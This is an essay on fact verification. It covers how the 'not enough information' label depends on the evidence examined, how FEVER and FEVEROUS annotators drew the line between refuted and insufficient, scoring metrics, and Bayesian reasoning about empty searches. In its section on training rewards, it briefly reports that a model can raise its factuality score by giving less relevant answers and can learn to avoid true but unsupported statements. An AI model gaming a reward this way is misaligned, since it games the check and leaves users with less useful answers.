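# When retrieved evidence does not settle a claim: the "not enough information" label and the limits of gold-evidence evaluation

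## What a verification label says, and about which evidence

Fact verification is the task of finding evidence that bears on a claim and deciding whether it supports or refutes the claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern for much later work. Its dataset contains 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. In a separate round, annotators labeled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". The first system for the task retrieved the Wikipedia pages most similar to a claim, selected the most similar sentences from them, and passed these to a classifier that chose one of the three labels.

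The label "not enough information", usually shortened to NEI, is harder to interpret than "supported" or "refuted" because its meaning depends on how much evidence someone looked at. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 datasets and found that most use these three labels. Seventeen have only true and false, and the rest add labels such as "partially supported" or "conflicting evidence".

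### Where people use verification

Checking public claims is the most familiar use. Professional fact-checkers can take hours or days to reach one verdict, so some recent work aims to be faster. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) built a system that searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to judge whether the results support it. They hired seven professionals to check 174 claims less than a day old and compared the verdicts. Individuals build such tools too. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving a home-built AI agent to check 82 photos from X overnight.

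AI developers use much the same procedure to grade their own models' answers. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model lists the factual claims in an answer. The same kind of model, with a web browser, then checks them in batches of ten and marks each one true, false or unsure.

The grade can also serve as a reward in training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compares several such rewards. In one, a language model extracts the claims from an answer, a search program finds the four best-matching chunks of text for each claim, and the language model checks the claim against them. Each chunk is 256 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. If the scoring counts a claim as wrong whenever these chunks fail to support it, the model in training learns to avoid true statements whose support the search missed. Another hazard, described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*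 (2025), is that a model can raise its factuality score by giving less relevant answers. The method is still in use. *MARCH* (2026), for example, trains cooperating agents to keep their statements to what the retrieved documents contain.

### Supplied evidence and found evidence

Tests of verifiers (the models or people that read a claim with evidence and give a verdict) differ in where the evidence comes from. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes three settings. In the gold-evidence setting, the verifier receives the documents that annotators recorded as deciding the claim. In the open-book setting, the system receives the claim and has to find evidence in a large collection such as Wikipedia. The open web can replace the collection. In the closed-book setting, a language model answers from memory.

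The choice of setting greatly affects scores. In 2023, Pan and colleagues' system scored 92.7 out of 100 with gold evidence on claims from FEVEROUS, a Wikipedia-based dataset, but 68.1 when it had to work from the ten best-matching paragraphs in Wikipedia. The models it used are now obsolete, but Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, found a gap of similar size with a small open model. They checked the same 293 claims twice. The first run used small stores of passages selected through the benchmarks' annotations. The second used the full collections, which were about twenty million Wikipedia passages or, for real-world claims, all the web pages archived for the claim. With one search per claim, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower in the second run.

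In *Reasoning-CV*, Zheng and Lee (2025) also separate tests by whether the verifier may answer NEI. They define gold evidence as knowledge that can determine whether a claim is true. By that definition, an NEI claim has no gold evidence, and FEVER records none for its NEI claims. A gold-evidence test that includes NEI claims therefore has to use other material as their evidence. Gold-evidence tests also assume that the annotators found the right documents and read them correctly.

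### The label as a function

The correct label is a function y(c, E), where c is the claim and E is a set of evidence. Its value is supported, refuted or NEI. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) explain in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that NEI is a property of the pair (c, E), so the same claim can have a different correct label when E changes.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) takes 800 claims that peer reviewers made about scientific papers and labels each one twice, once from the discussion between reviewers and authors and once from the manuscript. Based on the discussion, 84 claims were labelled "not determined", compared with 359 based on the manuscript. The same two language models did the labelling both times, with a human settling their disagreements, so the difference in evidence probably accounts for most of the change. Some of it may come from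 the task, since interpreting an author's reply differs from reading a paper.

Whether the claim is true is a separate quantity, t(c), which does not depend on E. A claim can be true even when no available document settles it, or when the only available document mistakenly contradicts it. Instructions to verifiers sometimes mix up y and t. One prompt in *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking project for African languages, defines "support" as the claim being accurate with nothing significant missing, but also requires the model to decide only from the provided document. A model cannot follow both instructions if it has learned elsewhere that a claim is true but the document never mentions it.

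Dropping the NEI label causes a related confusion. When Zheng and Lee reduce a three-label dataset to two labels, they treat NEI as a special case of "refute", which groups claims the evidence doesn't settle with claims it contradicts. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of the encyclopedic knowledge in language models, forbids this grouping in its verification prompt, on the ground that it would inflate the rate of false claims.

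Pavlíček and colleagues write J(c, E) for the verdict that a verifier returns. The verifier has read its evidence correctly when J(c, E) equals y(c, E), even if the evidence was misleading.

This leaves open when E is enough for a label other than NEI. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which deals with records of AI agents' transactions, gives a strict definition: evidence is sufficient if c has the same truth value in any two possible courses of events that would leave exactly the same evidence behind. This works well for transaction logs, where one can list the possible courses of events, but it is too strict for news reports, which could always be mistaken. *MiniVer-V* (2026), on the verification of short videos, uses a softer standard and counts evidence as sufficient if a rational fact-checker could confidently reach a verdict from it alone. Most fact verification relies on something like this,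 although two careful readers may differ on what "confidently" requires.

### One claim, four evidence sets

Here is an invented example. The claim c is "Tolland Bridge closed to all traffic on 12 May."

| Evidence set | What it contains | y(c, E) |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | City road log: "Tolland Bridge shut to all traffic 11 May, reopened 14 May." | Supported |
| E2 | Local news report: "Cars crossed Tolland Bridge as usual all day on 12 May." | Refuted |
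| E3 | Council minutes from April: "Members voted to close Tolland Bridge to all traffic for repairs. Date to follow." | NEI (near-miss) |
| E4 | Nothing: the search returned no results | NEI (empty search) |

The log and the news report cannot both be right. Suppose the bridge did close and the reporter confused it with another one. Then c is true, but y(c, E2) is still "refuted". A verifier that had only the news report and answered "refuted" read it correctly. E1 and E2 conflict, and some datasets have a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

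The council minutes are near-miss evidence because they share the claim's topic and nearly all its words but do not decide it. They could read the same whether the closure began on 11 May or on 20 May, so they fail the strict test of sufficiency, and they would not make a careful reader confident either. A verifier that relies on word overlap would probably answer "supported". The empty search is much easier to label because there is nothing to misread. The two NEI verdicts also call for different next steps, since a person who had read the minutes would look for the date of the repairs, while one whose search came back empty would try other search terms.

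### Four situations behind one label

In its weakest sense, an NEI verdict means that a particular evidence set E does not decide the claim c, written y(c, E) = NEI. Nothing follows about any other evidence set. By reading E alone, a verifier can establish an NEI verdict only in this sense.

The statement that nothing in the collection decides the claim is much stronger, because it means that y(c, E) = NEI for every E one could draw from the collection. FEVER defines its label this way, and annotators were to use it when no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim. Only an exhaustive search could establish that, but Thorne and colleagues advised their annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. An NEI label in FEVER therefore applies to all of Wikipedia, although it is based on a brief search of only part of it.

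Sometimes the search misses deciding evidence that is in the collection. Suppose the Tolland road log is online but the search engine failed to return it. NEI is then the correct label for the empty set E4 but the wrong one for the collection. The verifier cannot distinguish this case from one in which the log was never online, because it receives the same empty set in both. Telling them apart requires another search or someone who knows what the collection contains.

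The claim may also be too vague for any evidence to decide. "Tolland Bridge closed for a while" gives no date or length of time, so even a complete archive of road logs would not help. Thorne and colleagues excluded 6.63% of their generated claims as too vague or ambiguous, including "Sons of Anarchy premiered." Claims from real disputes are harder to clean up. In *Peerify*, an automatic tagger classed 356 of the 800 reviewer claims as subjective. Subjectivity is a related problem, since a manuscript can hardly settle whether its own contribution is significant.

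An NEI verdict can also be a mistake, with J(c, E) = NEI but y(c, E) ≠ NEI. In the small-store run by Pavlíček and colleagues, 34 claims were labelled NEI even though the annotated evidence settled them. For 33 of these, the model had the complete annotated evidence. It abstained on 15 and gave a supported or refuted verdict on the other 18, which automatic consistency rules then changed to NEI. One claim held that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The model had the sentence that refutes this and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to NEI, an error that a better search would not have corrected.

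### The basic scores

Benchmarks score a verifier by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, which are treated as correct. If annotators chose a gold label using different evidence from what the verifier had, any resulting disagreement counts against the verifier. The following invented test of 100 claims shows how the usual scores work.

| Gold label | Verifier: supported | Verifier: refuted | Verifier: NEI | Total |
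|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 54 | 3 | 3 | 60 |
| Refuted | 4 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| NEI | 12 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label: 54 + 14 + 5 = 73 out of 100, or 73%.

Precision and recall are calculated for one label at a time. Precision is the share of the verifier's NEI verdicts that are correct, here 5 of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of gold NEI claims that the verifier labelled NEI, here 5 of 20, or 0.25. A stricter verifier usually gains precision and loses recall. When Arya and colleagues required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, their system's precision for "supported" was 0.88, but they recommend a threshold of 25% for a better balance between precision and recall.

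F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R). In the table, F1 for NEI is 0.33. F1 stays close to the lower of P and R, so a verifier cannot make up for very poor recall with high precision.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so each label counts equally, however rare it is. Here the scores are 0.83 for supported, 0.70 for refuted and 0.33 for NEI, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.62. A verifier that answered "supported" to all 100 claims would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.25. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues chose macro-F1 as their main score for this reason. Accuracy is less misleading on FEVER's test set, which has 3,333 claims for each label, so guessing scores about 33%.

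Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. It is (p − q)/(1 − q), where p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected if each side had kept its own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. In the table, p is 0.73 and q is 0.48, so kappa is also 0.48, while the lazy verifier's kappa is zero.

Researchers mostly use kappa to compare annotators with each other. Thorne and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.68 for five annotators per claim, using a version of the formula for more than two people. Qiu and colleagues had two annotators check examples of insufficient evidence. The two agreed on 94.4% of them, but kappa was only 0.732 because nearly all the examples belonged in one category, which makes agreement by chance likely. The two figures imply that chance would have produced agreement on about 79% of the examples.

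Raw agreement without kappa can therefore be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that human checkers agreed with an automatic grader 75% of the time on whether a claim in a ChatGPT answer was factual. Two readers who each marked a random 85% of claims as true would also agree about 75% of the time. OpenAI did review the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans had.

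## The line between refuted and not enough information

A document can cast doubt on a claim without contradicting it, by leaving out something its author would probably have mentioned if the claim were true. Benchmark designers disagree about whether this is enough for "refuted". Thorne and colleagues told FEVER's annotators to answer NEI in such cases. Three years later, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) told annotators for *FEVEROUS* that they could often answer "refuted". The same claim, paired with the same evidence sentence, can therefore have different gold labels in the two benchmarks.

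### How FEVER's annotators chose a label

Thorne and colleagues drew sentences at random from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular pages in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They gave annotators one sentence at a time, along with the first sentence of each page it linked to, and the annotators wrote short claims, each about a single fact. For example, a sentence listing India's neighbours led to the claim "India borders 6 countries."

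Annotators then altered the claims by rephrasing them, negating them, making them more specific or more general, or replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar. "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become "Barack Obama visited France." Annotators could draw on their own knowledge, and the guidelines required only that public information could settle the altered claim. Many NEI claims probably began as statements that someone could check, but not with Wikipedia.

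In the second round, annotators labelled claims without seeing the sentence from which each one came. They worked through four steps:

1. Read the claim, then the opening section of the Wikipedia page about its main subject.
2. If one sentence settles the claim, mark it as supporting or refuting.
3. If a sentence helps but is not enough, add sentences from the opening sections of linked pages or of any other Wikipedia page.
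4. At the end of the page, submit the evidence. If there is none, press "Skip" and select "Not enough information".

Annotators decided whether the evidence settled a claim by imagining they had only the selected sentences and asking whether these gave them stronger reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. They could use common sense but not their own knowledge of the subject.

FEVER's NEI label is supposed to mean that nothing in Wikipedia decides a claim, but this procedure could not establish that because annotators saw only opening sections. If a claim names the school that a singer attended, and the school appears halfway down the singer's Wikipedia page, an annotator who followed the four steps would label the claim NEI even though Wikipedia decides it. The guidelines also define NEI another way, as the label for claims that other public sources might settle. Under that definition,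 claims that no public source could settle go into a separate category for ambiguous claims.

Thorne and colleagues calculated their kappa of 0.68 from a sample of 7,506 claims. They considered it encouraging because annotators on an earlier dataset had reached 0.7 on an easier task that did not require finding the evidence. They also checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2% correct. About 3% were faulty claims that annotators should have flagged. Only four examples had the wrong label, and most of the other errors were correct labels with insufficient evidence.

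This check is good evidence that annotators followed the guidelines, but weaker evidence that the NEI labels hold for all of Wikipedia. This is because a label counted as wrong only if it broke the guidelines, which told annotators to choose NEI if they reached the end of the page without finding evidence. Expert annotators who searched all of Wikipedia without a time limit found evidence that the first group had missed.

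### "Shakira is Canadian"

Because so many of the errors involved weak evidence, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to err on the side of caution. Their example was the claim "Shakira is Canadian". If an annotator finds only the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer", the label under FEVER's rule is NEI, because a person can hold two citizenships. To refute the claim, an annotator would need more explicit evidence, such as a sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship.

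The rule is less strict when only one answer is possible. A person has one place of birth, so a sentence that gives Shakira's birthplace as Colombia would refute the claim that she was born in Canada. FEVER's annotators worked out many such cases as they went along. They decided a page describing someone as an actor does not refute the claim that the person was a lawyer, since people change jobs. They needed evidence that a person was born after a film's release, or first acted at least a few years later, to refute the claim that the person appeared in it. The claim "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" was easier to refute because Armstrong had died by then.

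An annotator can't apply this rule without some outside knowledge. The sentence about Shakira doesn't mention dual citizenship, so the annotator has to know already that people can have two nationalities but only one birthplace. The rule also fits poorly with the general guideline, under which "refuted" would be correct because the word "Colombian" gives a reader stronger reason to disbelieve the claim than to believe it. In effect, Thorne and colleagues raised the standard for refutation from evidence that makes a claim unlikely to evidence that contradicts it.

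### How FEVEROUS relaxed the rule

FEVEROUS contains 87,026 claims with the same three labels. Its annotators could use whole Wikipedia articles, including tables, and its claims are more than twice as long as FEVER's on average. All four of FEVER's creators worked on it, but the team no longer favored an NEI verdict on the claim that Shakira is Canadian. Aly and colleagues call that verdict "rather forced and unnatural" because nothing in her Wikipedia article suggests she could be Canadian. They gave annotators a new question: "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" If the answer was yes, the label was "refuted".

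The guidelines relaxed the rule only for refutation, where annotators just had to show that one part of a claim was wrong. To label a claim "supported", they still needed evidence for every part, as far as possible. For example, the guidelines break one long sentence about a scientist called Mary Lamb and her sheep into five facts, all of which need checking.

In another example from the guidelines, the claim is "Lamb owned five sheep", and the evidence is that she owned many barnyard animals, "including two hens and four sheep". The word "including" leaves room for a fifth sheep, but the new rule still allows annotators to choose "refuted", because a reader who had seen the evidence would find the claim misleading. Aly and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people normally give as much information as the occasion requires. A writer who mentioned four sheep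 would presumably have mentioned a fifth. The researchers acknowledge that the verdict now depends partly on what an annotator expects to find in a Wikipedia article.

FEVEROUS annotators had to choose NEI when in doubt. In the guidelines' example, the claim is that Shakira was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, and the evidence is that she was diagnosed with diabetes at the age of 10. According to the guidelines, someone with specialised knowledge would recognise the claim as false, but the label is NEI because most people would not. Annotators also had to submit NEI if a claim took more than ten minutes, so some NEI labels may reflect a lack of time, as in FEVER.

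FEVEROUS annotators also had to record the most relevant evidence they found for NEI claims. Aly and colleagues wanted all three labels to be equally hard to predict, which would not be the case if only two of them came with evidence. The recorded evidence also makes the labels easier to check, because a second reader can read the passages and judge whether they leave the claim open. FEVER has no recorded evidence for its NEI claims, so a second reader would have to repeat the search.

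NEI claims make up about 5% of FEVEROUS (4,242 claims), compared with 26% of FEVER. The relaxed rule probably explains some of this difference, since it turns some NEI claims into refuted ones. It is hard to tell how much, because the two teams also wrote their claims differently and FEVEROUS's annotators had far more of Wikipedia to search.

Annotator agreement under the relaxed rule was slightly lower than FEVER's, with a kappa of 0.65. Aly and colleagues defend the rule by pointing out that kappa rose to 0.92 for claims on which annotators had selected identical evidence. That figure probably overstates how clear the rule is. Annotators select evidence partly to justify a verdict, so two people who disagree about the verdict will tend to select different passages and be excluded from the comparison. Pairs of annotators chose identical evidence for only 42% of claims. A better test would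 give both annotators the same passages and ask only for the verdict. In a third of the disagreements between two annotators, one of them had chosen NEI, which is a lot for such a rare label.

The correct label y(c, E) therefore depends on the labelling rule as well as on the claim and the evidence. A verifier that labels the claim "refuted" based on the sentence about the Colombian singer is wrong under FEVER's rule but right under the FEVEROUS rule. A model trained on both datasets will learn from examples that follow conflicting rules, unless developers specify which rule applies to each example.

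### Two ways to treat silence

In *LLMpedia*, a language model wrote encyclopedia articles from memory and a second model compared their claims with Wikipedia and other sources. The second model was told to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contained an explicit statement incompatible with the claim, and "insufficient", the study's term for NEI, if the evidence didn't address the claim. For example, if the claim is that a school was founded in 1920, a source that gives the year as 1850 refutes it, but a source that mentions only that the school is in Paris and teaches art is insufficient.

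The instructions did not fully work on their own, so the researchers added a program that searched the model's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed the verdict from "refuted" to "insufficient" when it found one. This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. They also had a person check 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia and 30 based on other websites. For Wikipedia, the person agreed with 81.8% of the "refuted" verdicts and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. For the other websites, the figures were 70% and 90%. The researchers' explanation is that people and models most often disagree about whether a source contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it. The samples are small, with only ten "refuted" verdicts from the other websites. The Wikipedia figures are also inconsistent, because the person reportedly agreed with 27 "refuted" verdicts but gave that label to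 only 24 claims.

The strict rule has a large effect on the study's main result. Among articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 30.5% of claims were insufficient and only 1.2% were false. As the subjects became more obscure, the insufficient share rose from 4% to 43%, while the false share stayed at 2% or less. *LLMpedia* presents this as a limit of the evaluation, which cannot verify what the model knows about obscure subjects. But the model may also invent more about these subjects, where nobody has written anything that would contradict it. A rule that doesn't count missing evidence against a claim can't distinguish between these explanations.

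Professional fact-checkers sometimes give weight to a lack of supporting evidence. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted false claims. For 5 of the 75 claims in their final analysis, the main ground was that no trusted evidence supported the claim, which they call a "no evidence assertion". This can be reasonable when credible sources would probably have reported the claim if it were true, as they point out about another claim, "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". The fact-checkers refuted that claim differently, by showing that it rested on a false premise about the vaccine's ingredients.

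A fact-checker may also reject an unsupported claim because whoever made it had the burden of proving it. Writing about law, Tuzet (2015) distinguishes cases where missing evidence is a good reason to believe something from cases where a conclusion follows from a presumption or the burden of proof. A court can reject a claim because the party making it had to prove it and did not, even if the judge has no idea whether it is true. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* similarly argues that some arguments from missing evidence are sound even if nobody could expect to know the truth. When fact-checkers reject a claim for this reason, "refuted" may only mean "unproven". "Unproven" would then be a better label, since most readers will take "refuted" to mean false.

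### What an empty search is worth

The argument from ignorance infers that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. Textbooks traditionally list it as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that some versions are legitimate reasoning about probabilities, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. They later proposed probability as a general measure of argument strength in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006).

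Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives a short proof that an unsuccessful search counts against a claim. Stephens assumes that the searcher is not already certain of the claim and is looking for something more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Finding nothing is therefore more likely if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, finding nothing makes the claim less probable.

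Stephens illustrates this with bear tracks. If a bear had visited a cabin in the snow, there would probably be tracks, so a person who looks around and sees none has some evidence that no bear came. A person who never looked has no such evidence, and neither does someone whose friend covers up any tracks, because the snow would look the same either way. A web search that finds no support for a claim is similarly uninformative if a company has deleted the pages that would have supported it.

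The proof does not show how much the probability should fall. That depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, d the chance that the search finds real support if the claim is true, and s the chance that it finds spurious support if the claim is false. I.e. d is the search's detection rate. If the search finds no support, the probability that the claim is true becomes

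p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − s)].

Suppose p is 0.30 and s is 0.02. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 are true and 700 are false. A search with a detection rate of 90% finds support for 270 of the true claims and misses 30. It finds spurious support for 14 of the false claims and none for the other 686. Of the 716 searches that find no support, 30 (about 4%) concern true claims. The table repeats the calculation for worse searches.

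| Detection rate | Empty searches per 1,000 claims | True claims among them | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 716 | 30 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 836 | 150 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 926 | 240 | 0.26 |
| 2% | 980 | 294 | 0.30 |

If the detection rate is 90%, an empty search makes the claim very unlikely. If it is 20%, the claim's probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.26. At 2%, the search is as likely to find support for a false claim as for a true one, so an empty result doesn't change the probability.

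This does much to settle the dispute. A fact-checker who spends a day looking for reports of a mass killing of sharks has a high detection rate, because journalists would have covered it, and can reasonably treat finding none as strong evidence that it didn't happen. The checking model in *LLMpedia* had to judge many kinds of details about often obscure people and places, using pages the researchers had found by searching only for the subject's name. The detection rate must have been low for many of those details, so "insufficient" was the safer verdict.

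The question that Aly and colleagues gave their annotators is also largely about detection rates, with a Wikipedia article in place of the search. Articles about famous singers usually give their nationality in the first sentence, so if Shakira were also Canadian, hers would probably mention it. It almost certainly would not mention a weekend she spent in Toronto. FEVER's rule gives NEI for both claims, although the article is much better evidence against the claim that she is Canadian.

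The calculation so far assumes that the search never finds evidence against a false claim. Suppose instead that it finds a contradiction for half of the false claims, or 350 out of 700. With spurious support for another 14, only 336 false claims produce no evidence. At a detection rate of 20%, 240 true claims also produce no evidence, so the probability that a claim with an empty search is true is 240 out of 576, or 0.42. This is higher than the 0.30 at the start, so the empty search is now a reason to believe the claim. This could happen with old rumours, if fact-checkers have had years to debunk the false ones while nobody has documented the true ones. It is less likely with new misinformation because, as Glockner and colleagues point out, evidence against it often does not exist until a fact-checker publishes some.

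A verifier can also be right about a claim for reasons that have little to do with the search. Glockner and colleagues found that less than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. If p is 0.10 and the detection rate is 20%, an empty search lowers the probability that the claim is true to 0.08. A verifier that answered "refuted" would be right 92% of the time, but it would have been right 90% of the time without searching. The FEVEROUS guidelines rule out this kind of reasoning. Annotators were not to consider how people had written the claims, for example by inferring that "Shakira is Canadian" was probably altered from "Shakira is Colombian".

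Working with odds can separate the effect of the search from the starting probability. A search that finds no support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − d)/(1 − s), whatever they were before. The factor is about 0.10 with a detection rate of 90% and about 0.82 with a rate of 20%. If "refuted" is meant to describe the evidence, the label should require a small factor, not just a low final probability.

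### When nobody knows the detection rate

But a verifier rarely knows its detection rate. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2009) argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" cannot be literally true, and is best understood as meaning that absence of evidence is usually very weak evidence. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, a comment on Sober's paper, accepts the mathematics but objects that people have no agreed way to put a number on it.

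The example is an expedition that looks for fossils of a creature intermediate between two species and finds none. If the creature never existed, finding nothing was practically certain. If it did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where and how it lived, whether any specimen became a fossil and whether a fossil ended up where the expedition was digging. Scientists can reasonably disagree about each of these. They will all accept that the result counts against the creature's existence, but they won't agree on how much. Strevens concludes that they cannot decide whether the creature probably never existed or "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

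The objection applies at least as well to a web search. Perhaps nobody wrote a page supporting the claim, or perhaps one exists in another language, behind a paywall or on the fifth page of results. Two evaluators could easily assume detection rates of 90% and 20% for the same search, and the table shows how far apart their conclusions would be.

An uncertain detection rate matters less when the search succeeds. In the same example, with p at 0.30 and s at 0.02, a claim for which the search finds support has a 0.95 probability of being true if the detection rate is 90%, and still 0.81 if it is only 20%. Strevens similarly argues that finding a fossil is overwhelming evidence that the creature existed, however unlikely the find was, because a creature that never existed cannot leave a fossil. This is a good reason for benchmarks to be more cautious about drawing conclusions from missing evidence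 than from explicit statements.

Strevens also sets aside expeditions that never completed their work, for example because the truck broke down on the way, since they provide no evidence in either direction. The equivalent for a verifier is a page that failed to load or a website that blocked the request, which should not be recorded as a search that found nothing. In *LLMpedia*, the researchers discarded pages that returned only a CAPTCHA, a paywall or a script. Of the subjects in their sample that Wikipedia did not cover, 28.2% had no usable page, and the researchers left these subjects out of the web results instead of counting every claim about them as insufficient.

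Evaluators can at least estimate a detection rate by running the search on claims they already know are decidable, such as the FEVER claims with recorded evidence. Thorne and colleagues found that the five best-matching Wikipedia pages contained complete evidence for 55.3% of supported and refuted claims, and the best 100 pages for 86.6%. If those were the detection rates in the earlier example, an empty search would lower the probability from 0.30 to 0.16 with five pages and to 0.06 with 100. Their search method is long out of date, but the same test works for any other method.

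Such an estimate is probably too high for claims from elsewhere. FEVER's claims were derived from Wikipedia sentences, so Wikipedia was bound to contain something relevant to most of them. A true rumour on social media may have no supporting page anywhere. A more careful evaluator would measure the detection rate separately for different kinds of claims, using recent claims that later turned out to be true and searching only pages that existed when each claim first appeared. Without such a measurement, NEI is the safer verdict when a search finds nothing, preferably with a note of what the search covered.

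An omission is easiest to interpret when the source aims to be complete. In the invented example of Tolland Bridge, suppose the city publishes a list headed "All road closures, May", and the bridge is not on it. The heading is a statement about every road in the city. If the list is accurate, the bridge did not close on 12 May, and "refuted" is correct even under a rule that requires an explicit contradiction. The instructions in *LLMpedia* might still lead a model to answer "insufficient", because no line on the list mentions the bridge.

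## How labels change with new evidence or another reader

A benchmark stores one label for each claim and may use it for years. That label can become misleading if new evidence changes y(c, E), or if a second careful reader disagrees about whether the same evidence is enough.

New evidence or another reader could change the label on the claim that Tolland Bridge closed to all traffic on 12 May. Suppose a benchmark's annotators found only the April council minutes and chose NEI. If the council later publishes repair dates that confirm the closure, a verifier that finds them and answers "supported" is right, but the benchmark still marks it wrong. Now suppose the annotators had instead found a log entry that read "Tolland Bridge shut 11 May, reopened 14 May". One reader will take "shut" to mean shut to everyone, while another will wonder whether buses or pedestrians could still cross. Neither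 has misread the log, though more evidence might settle the question.

### Finding evidence for FEVER's NEI claims

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that first checks a claim against DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. If the five most relevant facts do not settle the claim, the system searches the web and tries again with the five best snippets. It often found supporting or refuting evidence for claims that FEVER labels NEI. The researchers randomly sampled 150 NEI claims for which the system consistently found such evidence, and asked two graduate students and one language model whether the evidence was sufficient for the system's verdict.

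At least one of the two students accepted the evidence for over 70% of the claims, but this count is generous because it includes claims on which they disagreed. They agreed on 70.7% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.385. These figures imply that both accepted the evidence for about 69 claims (46%), only one accepted it for 44, and neither accepted it for the other 37.

Even on the stricter count, nearly half of the sampled labels no longer fit the evidence a system can find. The share for all of FEVER's NEI claims is probably lower, since the sample left out claims for which the system found nothing. The students may also have been lenient because their instructions included a reminder that the system had considered many more sources than it showed.

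The study doesn't separate three possible explanations. FEVER's annotators may have missed a sentence in the 2017 copy of Wikipedia, in which case the label was wrong from the start. The evidence may have been elsewhere on the web, in which case the label is still right for Wikipedia. Or someone may have published the evidence since. The system does use recent pages. It cited a 2024 newspaper article for another FEVER claim, that Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president.

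Adding a language model as a third judge is less useful than adding a third student. The system can use a language model to classify its evidence, and a similar model may wrongly accept the same weak snippet for the same reasons. Kolli and colleagues report that the model's agreement with the students varied. If a model accepts the evidence, that is a reasonable basis for choosing the claim for people to review, but weak evidence that its label should change.

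The researchers conclude that they were right to leave NEI claims out of their main test. This is hard to accept because neither student was satisfied with the evidence for a quarter of the sample, even though the claims were chosen because the system had found evidence on them. The system's accuracy on FEVER is 93.1% without NEI claims and 70.2% with them. Outdated labels may explain some of the difference, but the instructions for the web stage also forbid the language model to answer NEI, so it has to choose "supported" or "refuted" even if the snippets don't settle the claim.

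### Putting a date on the label

Some of this confusion would disappear if benchmarks recorded when their labels were correct. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 earlier datasets and found that none gave a reference time for its labels. The paper's own benchmark contains 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The verifier receives a reference time with each claim. For 46% of the questions, such as whether Apple's Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app, the answer can change over time. FEVER's fixed copy of Wikipedia partly serves the same purpose, provided the verifier searches that copy and not today's web.

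A date does not help if the deciding evidence existed all along but the annotators never saw it. *VISTA* (2025), a study of factual claims in conversations, compared its own labels with those of existing datasets and found a few turns labelled unverifiable that a reader could verify from earlier in the same conversation. The original annotators had judged each turn separately.

When Niwa and colleagues' three annotators disagreed, a "supported" or "refuted" verdict took precedence over NEI, even if the other two annotators had chosen NEI, because the verdict comes with a passage as evidence. This rule is sensible if the other two overlooked the passage, which could easily happen with about nine web pages to read for each claim. It is less sensible if all three read the passage and two thought it fell short, because the label then depends on whichever reader is easiest to persuade.

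### The same passage, different verdicts

People who read the same evidence often disagree about the label. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers rewrote yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine as almost 11,000 claims. Other workers then judged each claim against one section of a Wikipedia article at a time. They could not use outside knowledge or other pages, so everyone who labelled a section had the same evidence. A later version of the paper named the dataset AmbiFC.

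Two people labelled every section, and three more labelled a section if there was any sign of supporting or refuting evidence. Agreement was low (kappa 0.361). Labellers disagreed 31,144 times between "neutral", the paper's term for NEI, and one of the other two labels, compared with 6,248 times between "supported" and "refuted". About five in six disagreements were therefore about whether the section decided the claim at all, rather than whether it supported or refuted the claim.

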